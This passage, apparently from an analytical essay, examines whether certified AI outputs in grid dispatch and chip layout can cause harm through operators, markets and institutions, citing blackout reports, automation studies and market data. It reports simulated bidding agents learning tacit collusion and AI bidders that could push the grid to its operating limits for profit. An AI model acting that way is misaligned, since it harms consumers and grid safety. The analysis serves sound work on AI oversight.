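A layout AI chooses the placement of blocks on the chip. Tools designed to shorten wires tend to put connected blocks close together, which could bring the two shares next to each other without any intent to leak a key. Sign-off checks coupling between wires only for its effects on delay and false switching, so a layout could pass every check and still leak. Designers who know about this risk can add a rule that keeps the shares apart, though this takes some extra area and reduces speed somewhat.

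### Margins, grid codes and revised models

Defenders can fairly point out that no verified AI output caused any of these failures and safety margins absorbed most of them. During the Blue Cut fire, frequency fell by 0.133 Hz. Under NERC's standard, generators in the region are expected to run indefinitely at anything above 59.4 Hz, so the drop used less than a quarter of the 0.6 Hz margin below 60 Hz. In Virginia, frequency rose by less than a tenth of the corresponding margin above 60 Hz. Error-correcting codes also repair many flipped bits in memory.

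Margins work less well when many devices share the same flaw. Reserves typically cover the loss of the largest single power plant or line, assuming that plants don't fail together, but inverters with the same settings can. NERC's investigators simulated a grid with a lot of solar power and found that a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to voltages low enough to make them stop supplying current, about six times the loss in the fire.

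A safety margin also has to suit the problem that occurs. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems disconnected customers as designed, but they were meant mainly to counter falling frequency, and the problem was rising voltage. Simulations by the expert panel suggest that more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, wouldn't have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

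A better optimizer may also use up margins that nobody wrote down. Solvers that stop short of the cheapest schedule may leave lines and generators slightly further from their limits than the rules require. An AI that finds the cheapest schedule would remove that slack unless the safety specification required it, and an old error in the grid model could then cause damage that the slack had prevented.

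The defenders' other answer is to revise the models, and Albustami and Taha have developed a promising method for doing so. It calculates the voltage at each relay in the moments after an event and predicts which plants will disconnect next. Where data on a relay are missing, it uses bounds or reports the result as inconclusive. They tested it on four standard networks and a 2,000-node network that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time window it covers, and no plant it classified as safe disconnected within that window. The tests compared it with more detailed simulations rather than a real grid, and it covers only cascades caused by high voltage. Still, it would be much harder to get an output that triggers such a cascade past a verifier that included this method than past the standard checks.

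### How often a model leaves something out

Investigators write reports only when something fails, so these cases can't give a general error rate. The California search allows a rough estimate for one type of omission. It found eleven events in 267 days, or about 76,900 five-minute dispatch intervals. This rate of about one event per 7,000 intervals is somewhat higher than the illustrative error rate of one in 10,000 used earlier.

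The period begins with the event that prompted the search, which makes the rate look higher than it was. But the estimate could still be too low, because the search covered only solar inverters in one region and its measurements could have missed short interruptions.

None of the eleven events caused a blackout, as one would expect if most model errors are harmless. But zero blackouts in 76,900 intervals is weak evidence about rare blackouts. If the intervals are independent, a true rate as high as one in 26,000 would still produce no blackouts about 5% of the time. The earlier target of about 3.5 harmful errors in a billion intervals is roughly ten thousand times lower than that rate, so engineers would have to get the rest of the assurance from margins and from bounds on what their models omit.

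## How outputs act through operators and engineers

The third premise is that the people who handle a verified output add no important way for it to cause harm. This premise can be false even if the certificate is correct and every generator responds as modeled, because people also get information from reading a schedule.

Suppose the control room receives the windy-afternoon schedule at half past four. An operator sees that the batteries will be full by six and concludes that the evening is well covered. A maintenance crew then phones to ask whether it can take a transmission line out of service for three hours. The operator had meant to refuse but now agrees. The certificate covered the batteries and the gas plant with that line in service, so it did not cover the order to take the line out of service, which the schedule helped cause.

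Frequent verification helps here because the next certificate is based on the network without the line. But the verifier may then find that no schedule is safe, and the crew may need an hour to put the line back.

An optimizer's outputs can also affect its later inputs by influencing the engineers who set them. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a plan by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, to have engineers set the limits on congested parts of the network while software finds the cheapest dispatch within them. An engineer who has seen months of good schedules might set a limit slightly closer to what a line can carry. A verifier that takes the limits as given would then prove the next schedule safe against a weaker standard.

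### Decision support and closed loops

Many researchers want a person to make the final decision. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) argues that AI agents should not set safety boundaries or make grid-operating decisions on their own. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that takes less than a second to recommend a way to relieve an overloaded line, then leaves the decision to the operator. Ammann is more ambitious and hopes that guarantees will let AI work in domains that now need human oversight at every step.

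In decision support, the person who can stop a bad recommendation also controls equipment that the recommendation doesn't mention, such as the maintenance crew's line. In a closed loop, nobody has to read each schedule, but somebody still supervises the system and takes over if it fails. Months of correct schedules can affect how well that person does both.

Keeping a person in the loop is useful only if that person sometimes departs from the advice. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that if operators merely pass on instructions, the computer could activate a more reliable device instead. So anyone who relies on an operator's judgment as a safeguard has to accept that the operator affects the outcome. That effect may well reduce the risk, but the world model still has to describe or cover it.

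### Experiments with grid operators

The available experiments are small. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022), Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested an early prototype called ACAT, which uses a neural network to recommend actions that would prevent overloads or voltage problems if a line or transformer failed. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, solved problems on a simulated grid in a replica control room, alternating between trials with and without ACAT's advice. He often disregarded the advice, and his performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

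The advice may still have added to the participant's mental effort, which Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, estimated from variations in his heart rate. His effort was clearly higher with ACAT in three of the six scenarios they could analyze, and clearly lower in one. The tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, and some of its recommendations departed from normal practice. The advice seems to have taken up his attention without much effect on his commands. One person's reaction to a rough prototype is weak evidence of how a control room would treat a tool that is nearly always right.

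TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a more mature tool called GridOptions. It shows operators several ways to relieve congestion over the next day, with evidence for and against each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used it. The operators did 11 small tasks in the control room and scored 90 out of 100 for success, while their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three of them then used GridOptions freely, reported minimal workload and went through the screens in almost the same order.

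The three operators sometimes skipped the final screen, which shows the exact switching steps, because they already knew the steps. A complacent operator would skip it too. The study could not distinguish familiarity from complacency because it included no cases of poor AI advice. It also measured whether operators could use the tool, not how often they followed its advice. GridOptions also supplies no certificates, and certificates might make operators more willing to accept what they see.

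TenneT and its French counterpart RTE also belong to AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* reports that the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025. It describes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust but gives no results from them.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians made decisions about simulated trauma patients. Each clinician saw twelve AI recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. A similar test on a simulated grid could show how often operators notice bad advice, and whether they notice it less often when it comes with a certificate.

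### What British dispatch records show

These grid studies give no acceptance rate for AI advice. British records offer a rough substitute, although they measure departures from price order. NESO counts a "skip" when its control room uses a more expensive plant or battery where a cheaper one could have done the job. If the control room needs 5 MWh and passes over 2 MWh of cheaper offers, the skip rate is 40%. Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports that the rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. Some skips are unavoidable because engineers also have to respect network limits.

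NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports that individual operators' decisions had only a weak effect on the skip rate, though the analysis had clear limitations. The dispatch advice from NESO's software had a moderate effect. Dividing the grid into zones had one of the strongest effects, because operators accepted expensive offers in one zone while cheaper ones went unused in another. NESO says it groups plants and batteries into these zones to manage workload and to fit its dispatch algorithm.

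This partly supports the view that the influence is negligible, because one operator's habits seem to matter little. But the way people divided their work to suit the software had a larger measured effect than their individual judgment. This effect doesn't average out over many shifts, since everyone works with the same zones. These figures concern cost, and effects on safety might differ.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

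On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces how two control rooms lost track of the grid's condition that afternoon.

One belonged to MISO, which monitored reliability across much of the Midwest. Its state estimator combined measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, and a second program used this picture to test what would happen if a line or generator failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because it had no record that a line in another utility's area was out of service. An analyst corrected the record and got a good result. But he had turned off the estimator's automatic runs, which normally happened every five minutes, while he worked, and he went to lunch without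 turning them back on.

Nobody noticed until about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02 and the program still treated it as in service. An operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. Both programs were working normally again only at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on the network of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout started. The Task Force concluded that the line mattered only because it helped to disable MISO's estimator. Its entire contribution came through what people knew, so a model of power flows would have left it out.

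FirstEnergy's own control room lost its alarms at about 14:14. By 14:54 both the main server that ran them and its backup had failed. For over an hour nobody in the control room realized the alarms weren't working, although the company's computer staff were already working on the fault. At 15:05 the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped. Simulations showed that just before the trip the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Afterward it could not, and the rules gave operators 30 minutes to make it secure again. They didn't know the line had tripped, so they took no action. FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

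NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what the people and organizations involved decided, did and failed to do. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a description of the cause.

No AI output caused the blackout, so it can't be used to estimate residual influence, but it shows that a change in what operators see can determine what happens to equipment. A verifier that received FirstEnergy's outdated picture of the network might have certified schedules for a network that still included the Harding-Chamberlin line. A verifier that withheld certificates whenever the model and measurements disagreed would have given a clear warning, but somebody would still have had to interpret it. MISO had a warning of this kind at 12:15, and the analyst correctly treated it as a data problem.

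### Whether automation weakens operators' skills

Twenty years before the blackout, Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. She argued that automation leaves people with two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and makes them worse at both.

Monitoring is hard because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpracticed one overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had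 once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

She added that people can't check in real time whether a fast computer is following its rules. The British control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. NESO expects the complexity of the work to soon exceed "un-aided human cognitive capacity" (*Dispatch Transparency Forum*, 2026).

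A verifier solves part of this problem by checking every schedule against the rules. The operator then has to judge whether the world model still matches the grid. That is probably harder than checking a schedule, and if the model is usually right, operators will get little practice at it.

Newer evidence partly supports Bainbridge. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. A grid operator's work is more like those mental tasks than like hand-flying.

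*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports a larger decline among doctors. At four Polish centers, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

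In laboratory experiments with simulated control tasks, automated aids improved people's performance and reduced their workload, but people who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. An aid's failures also affected people's later behavior more than a run of successes did, so an operator who has seen a tool fail may check it more carefully. Operators would rarely have this reason to check a certified AI that almost never fails.

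AI may also help operators learn. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) notes that experienced operators have little time to train newcomers, and suggests that an AI assistant could help trainees explore how a grid behaves without first mastering every simulation program. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where manual control is unrealistic. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because operators would rarely need to step in.

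Operators' departures from procedure can also protect the grid. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in what people do is indispensable, and that few standard safety measures would work without it. If so, a tool that leads every operator through the same steps could increase the risk to the grid even as it reduces individual mistakes.

### Operators who might do anything

Defenders can reply that a verifier doesn't need to predict operators' attention or skill. It can assume that they might do anything their controls permit. If $U$ is the set of those actions, the verifier has to prove that schedule $x$ satisfies

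$$\forall u \in U:\ \text{Safe}(x, u)$$

Suppose two lines supply a city, each able to carry 1,000 MW, and the specification requires that either line alone could carry the full load. The schedule puts 800 MW on them. The operator's only possible action is to charge a battery in the city at up to 100 MW. The load is therefore at most 900 MW, which one line can carry, so the proof succeeds. It holds whether the operator is alert, asleep or influenced by a persuasive message. The schedule has to leave 100 MW of line capacity unused to allow for the battery.

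If the operator can also disconnect the lines, no schedule passes, because disconnecting both would black out the city under any schedule. If the verifier instead computes a bound on the probability of harm, the bound is 1 for every schedule. That bound is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a careful schedule from a reckless one.

An interlock that prevents the operator from disconnecting the second line while the first is out would make the proof work again. But operators sometimes need to cut off customers to save the grid. In the laboratory's test of ACAT, the operations manual allowed the participant to do this if voltage might otherwise collapse, and FirstEnergy needed to do it in 2003. Operators could also cut off customers by mistake, so removing this power would improve the bound, but it could make the real grid less safe.

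A worst-case operator might also do nothing. The rules in 2003 assumed that operators would restore security within 30 minutes of a failure, before another occurred. If they don't, the grid has to survive the second failure without their help. With 800 possible single failures, there are 319,600 possible pairs. An AI might be able to check them all, but keeping enough lines and generators in reserve to survive every pair would be very expensive.

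The set $U$ also includes more than the buttons in the control room. TenneT's operators give switching instructions by telephone, and a FirstEnergy operator spent part of that afternoon phoning power plants to ask for voltage support. A sound model would have to include whatever the people they call might do in response.

Engineers could give up the worst case and estimate how often operators make serious mistakes. Let $p$ be the certified chance of a blackout when operators act correctly, and $q_x$ the chance of a serious mistake after the control room has seen the sequence of schedules $x$. Then

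$$P(\text{blackout}) \le p + q_x$$

If both are one in a million a day, the bound is two in a million. If a year of faultless schedules makes serious mistakes five times as likely, the true bound is six in a million. To keep the proof sound, engineers would need a limit on $q_x$ that holds for every sequence the AI might produce. They would have to get it from experiments much larger than those on ACAT and GridOptions.

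### Engineers who review chip layouts

Chip engineers are easier to cover because the checks come after their work. If an engineer moves a block badly, sign-off programs test the changed layout just as they would test the AI's original, so verification doesn't depend on why the engineer moved it. In grid decision support, however, the operator acts after the verifier has finished.

This protection works only if sign-off comes after the last edit and nobody waives a violation that matters. It also covers only what the programs check, which leaves out leaks like those from the masked circuits. A careful reviewer might notice that two blocks are too close together, but might not look after seeing fifty clean reports from the same tool.

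An experiment with programmers suggests this worry is realistic. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to write code with fewer vulnerabilities. Current models write much better code than the one in that study, but better tools could increase people's confidence in whatever the tools fail to check.

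A chip company has more time than a control room to guard against this. Before sending a layout to the foundry, it can ask a second engineer who hasn't seen the sign-off results to look for problems the programs don't test for.

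## How outputs act through electricity and chip markets

Dispatch sets the price of electricity, so people react to a dispatch schedule even if they never see it. The fourth premise is that these reactions add no important way for a verified output to cause harm. This premise is easiest to doubt for batteries, car chargers and other equipment that can respond within minutes, because their response changes the demand that the next dispatch must meet.

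### How one dispatch affects the next

Suppose a region needs 1,000 MW. Its plants offer 600 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour, 300 MW at £50 and 300 MW at £90. The cheapest way to meet this demand uses all of the first two offers and 100 MW of the third. In many markets, every plant that runs earns the price of the most expensive offer in use, here £90. If batteries offer another 150 MW at £40, the £90 offer is no longer needed and the price drops to £50.

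Generators and batteries respond to prices by changing their offers. Flexible consumers respond by using more or less power, often without telling the operator in advance. The operator sees the new load only afterward and uses it to forecast demand for the next dispatch, which sets a new price.

A linear example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the price rises by $k$ pounds for every extra megawatt of forecast demand, and load falls by $b$ megawatts for every extra pound. The operator forecasts that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five. If $x_t$ is the gap between actual and normal load in interval $t$, then

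$$x_{t+1} = -bk\,x_t$$

so each round reverses the gap and multiplies its size by $bk$.

Let $k$ be 0.03, and suppose a burst of demand adds 100 MW for one interval. The next price is £3 above normal. If $b$ is 20, load drops to 60 MW below normal. The following price is then £1.80 below normal, and load rises to 36 MW above normal. Each deviation in load is $bk$ = 0.6 times the size of the last, so after an hour load is only about 0.2 MW from normal.

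If $b$ is 40, $bk$ is 1.2 and the disturbance grows. Load swings to 120 MW below normal, then 144 MW above, then 173 MW below. After 45 minutes, demand misses its forecast by about 950 MW, which is outside the 800 MW margin in the earlier example of a covered effect. Real swings would stop growing once consumers had nothing left to switch on or off. But frequent verification wouldn't stop them, because each new certificate starts from the latest load measurement, which includes the swing and carries it into the next price.

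Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analyzed a nonlinear version of this loop, in which consumers pay the wholesale price. They proved that the market is stable if demand is always less price-elastic than supply. (Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.) In the linear example, with price $P$ and demand $D$, the ratio of the two elasticities is

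$$\frac{bP/D}{P/(kD)} = bk$$

which gives the same threshold of 1. If the ratio never exceeds some $\theta$ below 1, they show that the volatility of supply is at most $C/(1-\theta)$, where $C$ depends on the size of outside disturbances. A market can therefore be stable and still swing a lot, since raising $\theta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the bound four times as large.

A ratio above 1 doesn't always mean instability. In one of Roozbehani and colleagues' examples it reaches 2, yet a refined version of the test proves the market stable. Volatility depends heavily on the share of demand that responds to price. In a simulated day with five-minute prices, they cut fixed demand to 7.5% of its usual level and replaced the rest with price-sensitive demand. Volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. It was 2.3 times as high in another simulation, which used different cost and demand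 curves and kept 70% of fixed demand. They conclude that exposing a small part of the population to real-time prices would not severely destabilize the grid.

The model assumes that lines and generators have no capacity limits and that consumers respond fully within one interval, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it estimates the size of the effect on any real grid. The old optimizer also set prices, so most of this feedback would cancel out if we counted only the influence a verified AI adds beyond its predecessor's. But all of the feedback would count against the certificate's bound if the certificate treated demand as independent of price.

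### Frequency jumps on the hour

The best measurements of a market's effect on grid equipment come from continental Europe, where frequency jumps when a new trading period begins. Traders there long bought and sold most electricity in hourly blocks. Generators step to a new output at the start of each block, while load changes smoothly.

Suppose load rises steadily from 60,000 to 62,000 MW over an hour and then keeps rising at the same rate. A generation schedule of 61,000 MW supplies exactly the right energy for the hour, but it is 1,000 MW too high at the start and 1,000 MW too low at the end. When the next hour begins, generation jumps by 2,000 MW and the shortage becomes a surplus. A verifier that checked only whether each hour's energy balanced would pass this schedule. If generation were scheduled by the quarter-hour, the largest mismatch would be 250 MW.

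On October 1, 2025, Europe's day-ahead electricity market moved from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. It counts deviations from 50 Hz of more than 75 millihertz, the largest deterministic deviation that ENTSO-E considers acceptable.

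| | Oct–Dec 2024 | Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz too high | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Time at least 75 mHz too low | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Hours with a peak deviation above 75 mHz | 458 | 288 |
| Hours with a peak deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 |

Even before the reform, frequency was outside the 75 mHz limits only about 0.3% of the time, though about a fifth of all hours included at least one such deviation. Part of the improvement may be chance, since a drop of similar size between 2017 and 2018 had nothing to do with this reform. But a longer-term trend is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the three months just before the reform had nearly eight hours of large deviations, which is relatively high for that season.

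Some of the problem moved to the quarter-hourly pattern, which grew stronger, and a sharp dip at 22:00 remained. Böttcher and colleagues think the dip may come from wind turbines that slow down or stop to comply with nighttime noise rules.

These jumps usually do little harm, but they use up reserves that the grid may need for something else. In January 2019 a large one coincided with a technical error in the frequency control system, and the grid shed about 1.5 GW of load.

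The effect also depends on the grid. *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021) reports that most of the largest hourly frequency deviations in continental Europe occur in the first five minutes of the hour. In Great Britain they are spread much more widely, which suggests that trading matters less there.

This evidence supports both sides. The timing of trades affects the physical grid even when every generator follows its schedule, but the jumps are regular, so engineers can predict them and add them to a world model.

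### Random delays for car chargers

Consumers' equipment can also respond at the same time. *UK Smart Charging Regulations*, from the documentation for the open-source charger software EVerest, gives the example of a single price signal that reaches car chargers across the country at 5 p.m. If a million 7 kW chargers started together, they would add 7,000 MW of demand almost at once.

British law deals with this through *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which require home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) lists protecting grid stability among the rules' purposes.

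With random delays of up to ten minutes, the million chargers would add about 12 MW of demand per second instead of 7,000 MW at once, so other plants would have time to raise their output to match.

The delay would also help in the linear example. If all the flexible load came from these chargers, about half the response to a new price would arrive before the next five-minute dispatch and the rest before the one after. The gap would then follow

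$$x_{t+1} = -\frac{bk}{2}\,(x_t + x_{t-1})$$

which is stable for any $bk$ below 2. With $b = 40$ and $k = 0.03$, the swings that used to grow by 20% a round would shrink by about 23% a round. So a cheap rule can make the market's response much safer without anyone having to predict how drivers behave.

However, chargers that provide demand-side response are exempt from the delay, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained* by the British charger maker myenergi. A network company or energy supplier can request changes to their charging, so they are the chargers a dispatch AI would be most likely to control. A certificate for that AI's instructions would need its own limit on how many chargers can switch at once.

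Equipment can also synchronize without a price signal. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, found a pattern in grid frequency that repeats exactly once a minute on several continents. They traced it mainly to backup batteries for computers and other sensitive equipment, whose controllers run tests every minute, often by synchronized clocks. In the Nordic grid the pattern regularly exceeds 10 mHz. In Britain the frequency swings have grown, though the power swings behind them barely have, because the grid now has less spinning mass to resist them. A bound on synchronized behavior that was sound five years ago may therefore be too loose today, even if the devices haven't changed.

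### Automated battery bidding in Australia

Battery owners use software to bid in electricity markets. Australia's National Electricity Market runs a new auction every five minutes, in which a battery can offer power in ten price bands. Owners fix the prices the day before but can "rebid", or move capacity between bands, until shortly before each dispatch. Software now makes the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable plants, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026).

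Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied what happens when competing battery owners use the same bidding software. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier he could identify. Batteries on the same software tended to bid alike and to rebid at the same time. A July 2025 reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. It helped batteries respond to scarcity more efficiently but made bids from the same software even more alike.

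Batteries with the same forecasts would tend to bid alike, so similar bids don't prove that the software puts its customers' joint profits first. To separate the two explanations, Eschenbaum estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth later in the day. He then took capacity that a battery had priced too high to sell, lowered its price to the market price, and recalculated the auction. If the owner would have earned more, the original bid was hard to explain as an attempt to maximize that owner's profit.

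During the evening peak, batteries did not make some profitable sales that would have reduced the earnings of rival-owned batteries on the same software. The effect appeared only where one supplier's software ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. As a check, Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 matched groups of batteries on different software, and none fit the bids as well as the real groups.

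The cost was modest, with a typical effect on the regional price of $1.28 per megawatt-hour and a total cost to consumers that Eschenbaum puts at about $5.5 million a year. That total is calculated with all other bids held fixed, so it isn't a forecast of what would happen if the software changed.

Holding back battery capacity costs money, but its connection to blackouts is weak, because the operator could still have bought that capacity at a higher price in an emergency. The more serious safety risk is probably that so many batteries depend on two products. A software fault or an unusual price could make them all do the wrong thing in the same interval, and a model that treats them as independent would underestimate the result.

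There is little evidence about how the software behaves under stress. The Australian Financial Markets Association reports in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that its members have seen little of this behaviour, and that some worry frequent late rebids could separate dispatch from efficient price signals. Fluence, which sells one of the two products, describes most rebids in its own 2026 submission to the same consultation paper as a mix of human intention and algorithmic execution. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software, because the calculations are too complex and the market moves too quickly.

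### Simulated collusion

Eschenbaum's evidence comes from real bids and concerns shared software. Independent bidding programs could also learn to keep prices high without any agreement or common supplier, but in electricity markets the evidence for this still comes mainly from simulations.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a small grid with four competing generators. Each generator's bidding program learned by trial and error over 100,000 rounds. The programs couldn't communicate and saw only prices and their own results. Across 18 versions of the market, prices were generally above the competitive level, modestly so when power lines had unlimited capacity and much more so when capacity was limited.

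High prices don't prove collusion, because a generator behind a full transmission line can charge more without anyone's cooperation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious cases and forced one generator to undercut the others. In two of them, competitors lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. This response disappeared when the bidding programs had no memory and gave much less weight to future profit, although bids remained fairly high. The third case looked like ordinary market power.

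They call the results an alarm bell and don't consider them conclusive. Demand was fixed in every simulation, so the simulations did not test the price feedback in the linear example. The results also don't show that such bidding would make a blackout more likely.

Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the electricity market's rules, warn in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* that self-learning programs could seek profit by pushing the power system to its operating limits. A bidding program might learn, for instance, that prices rise when a certain line is nearly full, and then bid to keep it nearly full. A verifier would still enforce the line's modeled limit, but the grid would spend more time close to that limit, where errors in the equipment model matter most.

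### Modeling or limiting the market's response

Defenders can reply that engineers should add the market to the world model. One way is to bring flexible consumers into dispatch by having them state in advance how much they would use at each price. AEMC's *Draft rule determination IPRR* (2024) proposed this for groups of home batteries, community batteries and large flexible loads, which would submit bids, help set prices and follow dispatch instructions. The commission made its final decision in December 2024, according to AER (2026).

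This replaces a reaction the operator has to guess with an instruction the verifier can check. It won't capture every device, though. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* argues that computing and communication limits make it infeasible to dispatch millions of small devices centrally.

The verifier also can't infer from today's bids how firms will bid tomorrow, after they have seen today's prices. The doctoral thesis *Balance of Power* found that errors in the Australian operator's price forecasts are becoming larger and more frequent. A battery that relied on those forecasts could lose between 6% and about 50% of its trading revenue. If the operator can't predict prices well a few hours ahead, we seem far from having a precise model of how bidders will react.

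A bound is more realistic than a precise model. Suppose outside events change load by at most $w$ megawatts per interval, and engineers can show that $bk$ never exceeds some $\theta$ below 1. The gap between actual and normal load then eventually stays within

$$\frac{w}{1-\theta}$$

With $w = 50$, that is 125 MW if $\theta$ is 0.6 and 500 MW if it is 0.9. The verifier could require enough reserve to cover the gap and the forecast errors it causes, and the proof would then hold regardless of why consumers responded. This is a sound overapproximation of the market's short-run response.

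The limit on $bk$ is hard to guarantee because both numbers change. Every new battery or price-sensitive charger can raise $b$, so operators would have to keep measuring it, perhaps through pricing trials. The value of $k$ rises steeply when supply is short, because each extra megawatt then comes from a much more expensive plant. With $b = 20$, an increase in $k$ from 0.03 to 0.3 would raise $bk$ from 0.6 to 6, so a limit that engineers measured on ordinary afternoons would fail during a shortage, when it matters most.

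Instead of relying on measurements, the operator could limit how much the price that consumers see can change. If the limit is £5 per interval and $b$ is at most 20, the price can move load by at most 100 MW per interval. However, consumers would also cut their demand less during a shortage, and Roozbehani and colleagues note that more responsive demand may be worth having when supply is volatile. The most cautious bound would assume that all flexible load might switch at once. It would be sound but very expensive, since the million chargers alone would require 7,000 MW of reserve.

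So the reply works fairly well for consumers' short-run reactions if operators keep the limits up to date. It works less well for firms that choose their bids strategically, and it doesn't cover investment decisions, which take years.

### Outputs that barely affect prices

Some grid outputs have little effect on the market, and local voltage control is probably the best example. It adjusts transformer settings, switches capacitor banks, and changes how much reactive power inverters supply or absorb. The energy price reflects the cost of supplying one more megawatt of active power, so these adjustments usually affect it only through small changes in the energy lost as heat in the lines. The market effect is larger if poor voltage control forces the operator to run an expensive plant nearby. Outputs with almost no market effect can still be dangerous, as the Iberian blackout shows, since voltage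 control was central to it.

An AI output can affect a market even when its task is fast and technical. In Australia, batteries that correct grid frequency within seconds sell that service in auctions linked to the energy market. Power committed to frequency control can't be sold as energy, or vice versa, so an AI that assigned batteries to frequency control could also change energy prices.

Chip layouts affect markets slowly. A better layout can make a chip faster, cheaper to produce or less power-hungry, which may change its price and sales, but only after months of manufacturing and testing, when the company has set a price and launched the product. Customers' reactions then influence the next design, because the existing layout has already been manufactured. One round of this feedback takes a product generation, while a five-minute dispatch market has more than 100,000 rounds a year.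 A chip company therefore has time to notice an unexpected response and change its price or production before the next round. This makes the fourth premise much easier to accept for a single layout than for a year of dispatches.

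## How outputs act through institutions over time

The fifth premise is that, within the certificate horizon, institutions add no important path from a verified output to harm. This is easy to accept when the horizon is five minutes of dispatch, but harder when it is years, because companies respond to what their AI has done.

### Reserves, staff and power lines

Nobody seems to have measured whether certified dispatch leads grid companies to spend less on safety, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 MW of reserve. Its new dispatch AI handles changes in the wind better than the old optimizer did, and for five years the grid never needs more than 700 MW of that reserve. The finance department notices that the other 300 MW has sat idle since the company installed the AI. The company asks its regulator for permission to drop it, and the regulator, having seen half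 a million valid certificates, agrees. From then on, the verifier checks dispatch for a grid that has 700 MW of reserve.

If the AI has reduced the need by 300 MW, the cut puts the risk back where it was and the company keeps the savings. But five quiet years are weaker evidence than they look. If larger needs arise at random an average of 0.6 times a year, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in five years, so the record can't rule out a shortage every twenty months or so. A fixed rule, such as requiring reserves to cover the loss of the largest plant, would help by preventing the company from going below that level however good its record is.

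The same logic applies to staff cuts, but they are harder to reverse. A company can often buy more reserve within months, while a new dispatcher may need years of experience to run the grid by hand. If the company has let half its dispatchers go, it has fewer people to take over when the verifier rejects every schedule, even if those who remain have lost no skill.

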